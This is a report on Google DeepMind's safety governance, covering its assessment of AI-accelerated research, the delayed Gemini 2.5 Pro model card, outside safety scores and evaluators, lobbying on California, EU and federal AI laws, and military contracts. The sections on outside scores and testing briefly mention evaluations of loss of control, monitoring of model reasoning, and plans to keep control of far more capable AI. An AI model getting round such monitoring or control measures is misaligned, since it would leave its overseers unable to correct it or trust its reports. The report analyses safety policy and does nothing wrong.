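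When Google DeepMind assesses most risks under the framework, it has to allow for outsiders who might try harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does itself, so for this risk it can use evidence from its own work as well as formal tests.

Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

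On this evidence, Argon was below the critical level for acceleration, so this level gave Google no reason to delay release or move to level 3 security. The conclusion depends partly on the explanation for Argon's above-trend score, which outsiders can't check without the company's internal records. The News International reported on 29 November that Kavukcuoglu had said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His statement is a good reason to repeat the assessment, because the critical level is defined by how much AI has sped up progress. It doesn't show that the October finding was wrong, because Google had released more Gemini 4 models by late November.

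### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the model was experimental.

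The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google DeepMind promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon" and a full technical report after the 2.5 models became generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, called the card meager. A Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Fortune reported that Bankston worried this might leave out models later adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

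People had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before Google published fuller results in later documents, including a technical report in June. The results showed that the model had crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to set a timetable for publishing safety reports. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models, though much of the complaint was about when the public could read the results. TIME reported the exchange in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025).

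The wording of the Seoul commitments makes a breach hard to prove. Google promised to assess risks before deployment, and it said it had done so. It also promised to be open about how it was carrying out the commitments, but the text set no deadline and allowed exceptions for sensitive information.

The White House commitment is a stronger basis for the charge. It covered "all new significant model public releases" and made no exception for experimental ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well above the 2023 threshold, and the public could use it from March. Google published no report until 16 April, and that day's model card did not include the full dangerous-capability results. This commitment had no deadline either, so Google can argue that it was late rather than in breach. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and this one came after the public had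 started using it.

Limited releases could raise a similar problem. Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, but in early November Carbon was not among the recent entries on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. The White House wording covers only public releases, so the lack of a card would not breach it. Still, a restricted release can include many organisations, and they need the same information.

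### Outside scores

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments, using a detailed scoring guide and public evidence of whether each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Because only public disclosures counted, a company that scored zero could have had either poor security or good security it had not disclosed.

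The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, uses a broader method in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Google DeepMind received a C (2.08 on the US grade-point scale), up from a C− (1.76) in July. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's.

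These grades depend on the experts' views about what a careful company should do, and the institute has long argued for much stricter limits on AI. The grades are most useful for comparing companies. Google DeepMind was close behind the two leaders and well ahead of the other five, but the gap reflects disclosure and policy as well as model safety.

### Who can test Google's models

Google says it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3. The two organisations also have a memorandum of understanding covering access to Google's proprietary models, joint publications and research on subjects such as monitoring how models reason. In May 2026 the institute's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced an agreement with Google DeepMind to test models before release.

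For a typical Gemini release, outsiders don't know how many days the government testers had, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, or what they found. It is also unclear whether a bad result would delay a launch. The Launch Review forum makes that decision, and both governments' testing is voluntary.

Google also obtained assessments of Gemini 3 from private evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. In its February progress report, Google wrote that outside scrutiny "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in its framework. That claim is too strong if the evaluators only tested models. To check whether Google had followed its framework, evaluators would also need to see how staff set the alert thresholds and what the forum knew when it approved a release.

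Two of Google's competitors have begun to give outsiders that kind of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's arrangement involves fewer organisations but seems to give its assessors a broader view of the company.

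Google DeepMind had not publicly announced an equivalent by early December 2026. Its Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none in the chapters on AI research and loss of control. Access to the company's internal work would help an assessor most with those two risks. Someone embedded at Google DeepMind could, for example, examine the code changes behind the 88% figure and ask engineers how much the AI had contributed. The AI responsibility team's move to Global Affairs makes such an independent check more valuable.

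## Lobbying on AI laws and supplying governments

Since 2024, legislators in California, Brussels and Washington have tried to turn companies' safety promises into legal duties. Google has been more willing to accept duties to publish its safety procedures than duties that would let others sue it or stop a release.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties, attack infrastructure or build weapons of mass destruction, and to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers and given legal protection to employees who reported dangerous models.

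Google opposed the bill even though Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework that May and was already testing for several of the same dangers. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". It declined to comment on the whistleblower provisions. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that the companies' real worry was liability. That is plausible, because a company can revise its own framework but not a law that a court is applying to it.

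Some current and former DeepMind employees disagreed with Google about California's AI bill. *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reports that in September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Axios gave no separate figure for DeepMind, so the statement is poor evidence of how common this view was inside the lab.

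Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, when a smaller model could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. Wiener's office said in a California Senate press release that the bill wrote into law voluntary commitments that Google and others had already made. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's general duty to prevent catastrophic harm.

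Anthropic endorsed SB 53 by name before it passed. Google wrote in its June 2026 white paper that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting, but it didn't name the laws. Although the description fits SB 53 well, a general statement nine months after the signing is much weaker evidence of support than an endorsement made while the outcome was in doubt.

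The law also fills a gap in the voluntary promises. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, by the day they deploy it. If this rule had applied in March 2025, the 22-day wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card would probably have broken it.

A Massachusetts proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. These evaluators would review more, and more often, than the yearly auditors in Google's FARO plan. Google and Anthropic took different sides on the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

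### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before releasing it, and report serious incidents. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

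Google said on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the code, though Meta refused to. In the announcement, Walker warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He objected to departures from existing EU copyright law, steps that would delay approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

Google made a real concession by signing the code, because the code gives outsiders a larger role than SB 53 does. But signing was also an easy commercial choice, since the Act binds Google either way and a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the AI Office that it complies by some other means. The public gains less than the regulator, because the AI Office receives the full model reports while companies have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

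### One national standard or fifty

In March 2025, Google responded to a White House request for ideas for the administration's AI Action Plan. Google asked the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", that is, to override state laws with a federal one. It also wanted continued access to training data, regulation based on existing rules, and faster government purchasing of AI.

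The plan the White House published in July gave Google part of this. It told agencies to withhold AI funding from states with "burdensome" rules, but left states free to pass laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.

Supporters of preemption argue that a model is the same product in every state. If California and New York require different audits, a developer pays for both and the public may be no safer. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster.

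These numbers provide little information about frontier models. The $600 billion figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and the count includes AI bills of every kind. Larter mentioned two states, California and New York, when he described American frontier rules in the February 2026 interview *Owen Larter of Google DeepMind*. Two similar laws are inconvenient but manageable for a company of Google's size. The case would be stronger if more states followed Massachusetts and set conflicting testing schedules.

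Opponents reply that preemption can remove state rules before any federal rule replaces them. Congress nearly did this in 2025 with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were pressing senators to pass it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again with no federal safety standard to replace them.

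The reply is weaker against a bill that includes federal rules. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have required model cards, independent audits and incident reports, and barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" in those areas.

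Critics then had to argue that the federal rules were too weak to justify losing the state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups did so in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, with binding standards set by government. They wrote that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", an objection that also applies to an industry-funded body like FARO.

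By then Google had softened its language and, in the white paper, no longer asked Congress for preemption. It wrote that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security matters, which could mean overriding state laws or just doing more than the states do.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Trahan announced in November that her revised bill would let stronger state laws stay in force. Two rival proposals would do the same. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, and Google's plan can be compared with them.

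| Proposal | Who examines the models | Control over release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government must approve each advanced model | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a model | Survive |
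| Google's white paper | Auditors check procedures at first, and perhaps models later | Company attests that it followed its framework | Not addressed |

Google had not publicly backed or opposed any of the three by early December. OpenAI had endorsed the original FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. TechNet, an association of technology executives that includes Google, welcomed that version as part of a continuing conversation but did not endorse it.

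The revised FRONTIER Act is closest to what Google asked for, since it relies on independent reviewers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which is furthest from what Google asked for, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties and let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Most of the act's provisions would take effect after 18 months.

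Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also described the MONITOR Act's approval system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. Google may therefore have to follow such rules before Congress votes on any of them.

### Do Google's lobbyists contradict DeepMind's leaders?

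Hassabis and Global Affairs both want a national system, and the plan in Hassabis's July essay depends on a federal body rather than on the states, so their positions on preemption do not clearly conflict.

They differ on how much power that system should have. Hassabis's plan for mandatory testing is closer to the MONITOR Act than to Google's white paper. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act could directly impose the kind of slowdown he backed in September, and Google has not endorsed it. That doesn't prove bad faith, because someone can want a slowdown and still think this bill is badly designed. But lawmakers who hear Hassabis's warnings should not assume that Google's lobbyists will ask for the powers he describes.

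Global Affairs' statements on child safety can also be compared with reported industry lobbying. In the white paper, Google asked for federal rules that would require chatbots to remind children they are not people, respond to talk of suicide with crisis resources, and avoid game-like rewards. Three months later, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot rules that would exempt some of their key products. A company can support a rule in general while trying to narrow its scope, which affects which children the rule protects.

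Official disclosures reveal little about how much Google spends on this work. US law requires a company to report its total spending on federal lobbying each quarter and the issues it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each. Alphabet's reports for 2024 total about $15 million, which covers AI, antitrust, privacy, tax and many other issues. Google unified its dealings with Congress, the administration and think tanks in a US Federal Affairs team that year, according to PPC Land's *Google backs 14 bipartisan bills to shield US workers*.

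### Governments as customers

Google's submission to the AI Action Plan also urged the government to "lead by example in AI adoption", and Google sells AI that a government could adopt. At DeepMind, Larter's team both runs the lab's partnerships with governments and leads its efforts to shape regulation in the US, the UK and the EU, according to his Ditchley Foundation biography, *Owen Larter*.

A British partnership, announced in December 2025, was larger than the Indian one. DeepMind agreed to open an automated materials laboratory in the UK, give British scientists priority access to some of its scientific tools, explore uses of Gemini in schools and government, and do more research with the UK AI Security Institute.

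Critics of such arrangements see a conflict of interest. An official who relies on DeepMind to explain what AI can do may also have to decide how strictly to regulate it. If the official's department has built its services on Gemini, strict rules could disrupt its own work. Google DeepMind's job advertisement for a *Head of Frontier Policy Partnerships*, who would lead these partnerships, supports the concern. The person hired would build "trust-based relationships" with governments, shape their regulations, and turn their needs into projects and "potential commercial opportunities". Applicants needed experience in pursuing business that came out of policy discussions.

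The argument in favour is that governments need to understand AI to regulate it. Few ministries can afford to hire people who have built frontier models, and officials who use a system every day learn where it fails. The same job included helping governments prepare for AGI. Larter told his Indian interviewer that companies have a responsibility to share what the technology can do now and where it is going.

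Both arguments are sound, and how much each counts depends on the deal. IIT Bombay's grant creates little dependence, because Gemma is free to download and run. A ministry that moves its records and daily work onto Gemini would find it much harder to switch suppliers. Google recommended in 2025 that the US government buy compatible systems from several suppliers. That advice suited Google, which was trying to win business from Microsoft, but following it would also protect a regulator's freedom to act. Having separate DeepMind staff handle partnerships and regulation would help too, but the job advertisement rules that out.

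### From Project Maven to classified work

Work for military customers has caused the most conflict inside the company. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and Pichai published the company's AI Principles in June of that year. Google promised not to build weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, or technology whose purpose violated international law and human rights. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

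On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden uses. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for AI leadership in a more complex geopolitical landscape and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on national security. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

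Their reasons support working with democratic governments on defence, much of which the 2018 principles already allowed, but don't explain why Google needed to drop the ban on weapons. The ban was also easier to check than the new rule, under which Google decides what oversight is appropriate. An outsider who learned of a weapons contract would have known that Google had broken the ban.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. In December it launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its roughly three million staff, with Gemini as the first model. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate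 human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful military decisions. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to drop its own limits on those uses, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk.

### Protests and the union campaign

In May 2024, well before the classified deal, about 200 DeepMind staff (roughly 5% of the lab) signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, TIME reported. They cited Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The month before, Google had fired about 50 workers across the company after sit-ins over the same contract.

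The change to the principles brought the campaign new members. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. A year later, more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, asked Pichai to refuse classified work, arguing that Google could not see how the military used its models on secret networks. In May 2026, union members at DeepMind in London voted to seek formal recognition for the Communication Workers Union and Unite, partly to press for the return of the weapons pledge.

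The Maven protest succeeded when Google had one modest contract to give up and few rivals competing for it. Staff now want it to abandon a much larger business that competitors would take. Union recognition would give them a permanent organisation but not much legal power over this issue. If a British employer refuses to recognise a union voluntarily, the statutory procedure gives the union a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still choose its customers without the union's consent.
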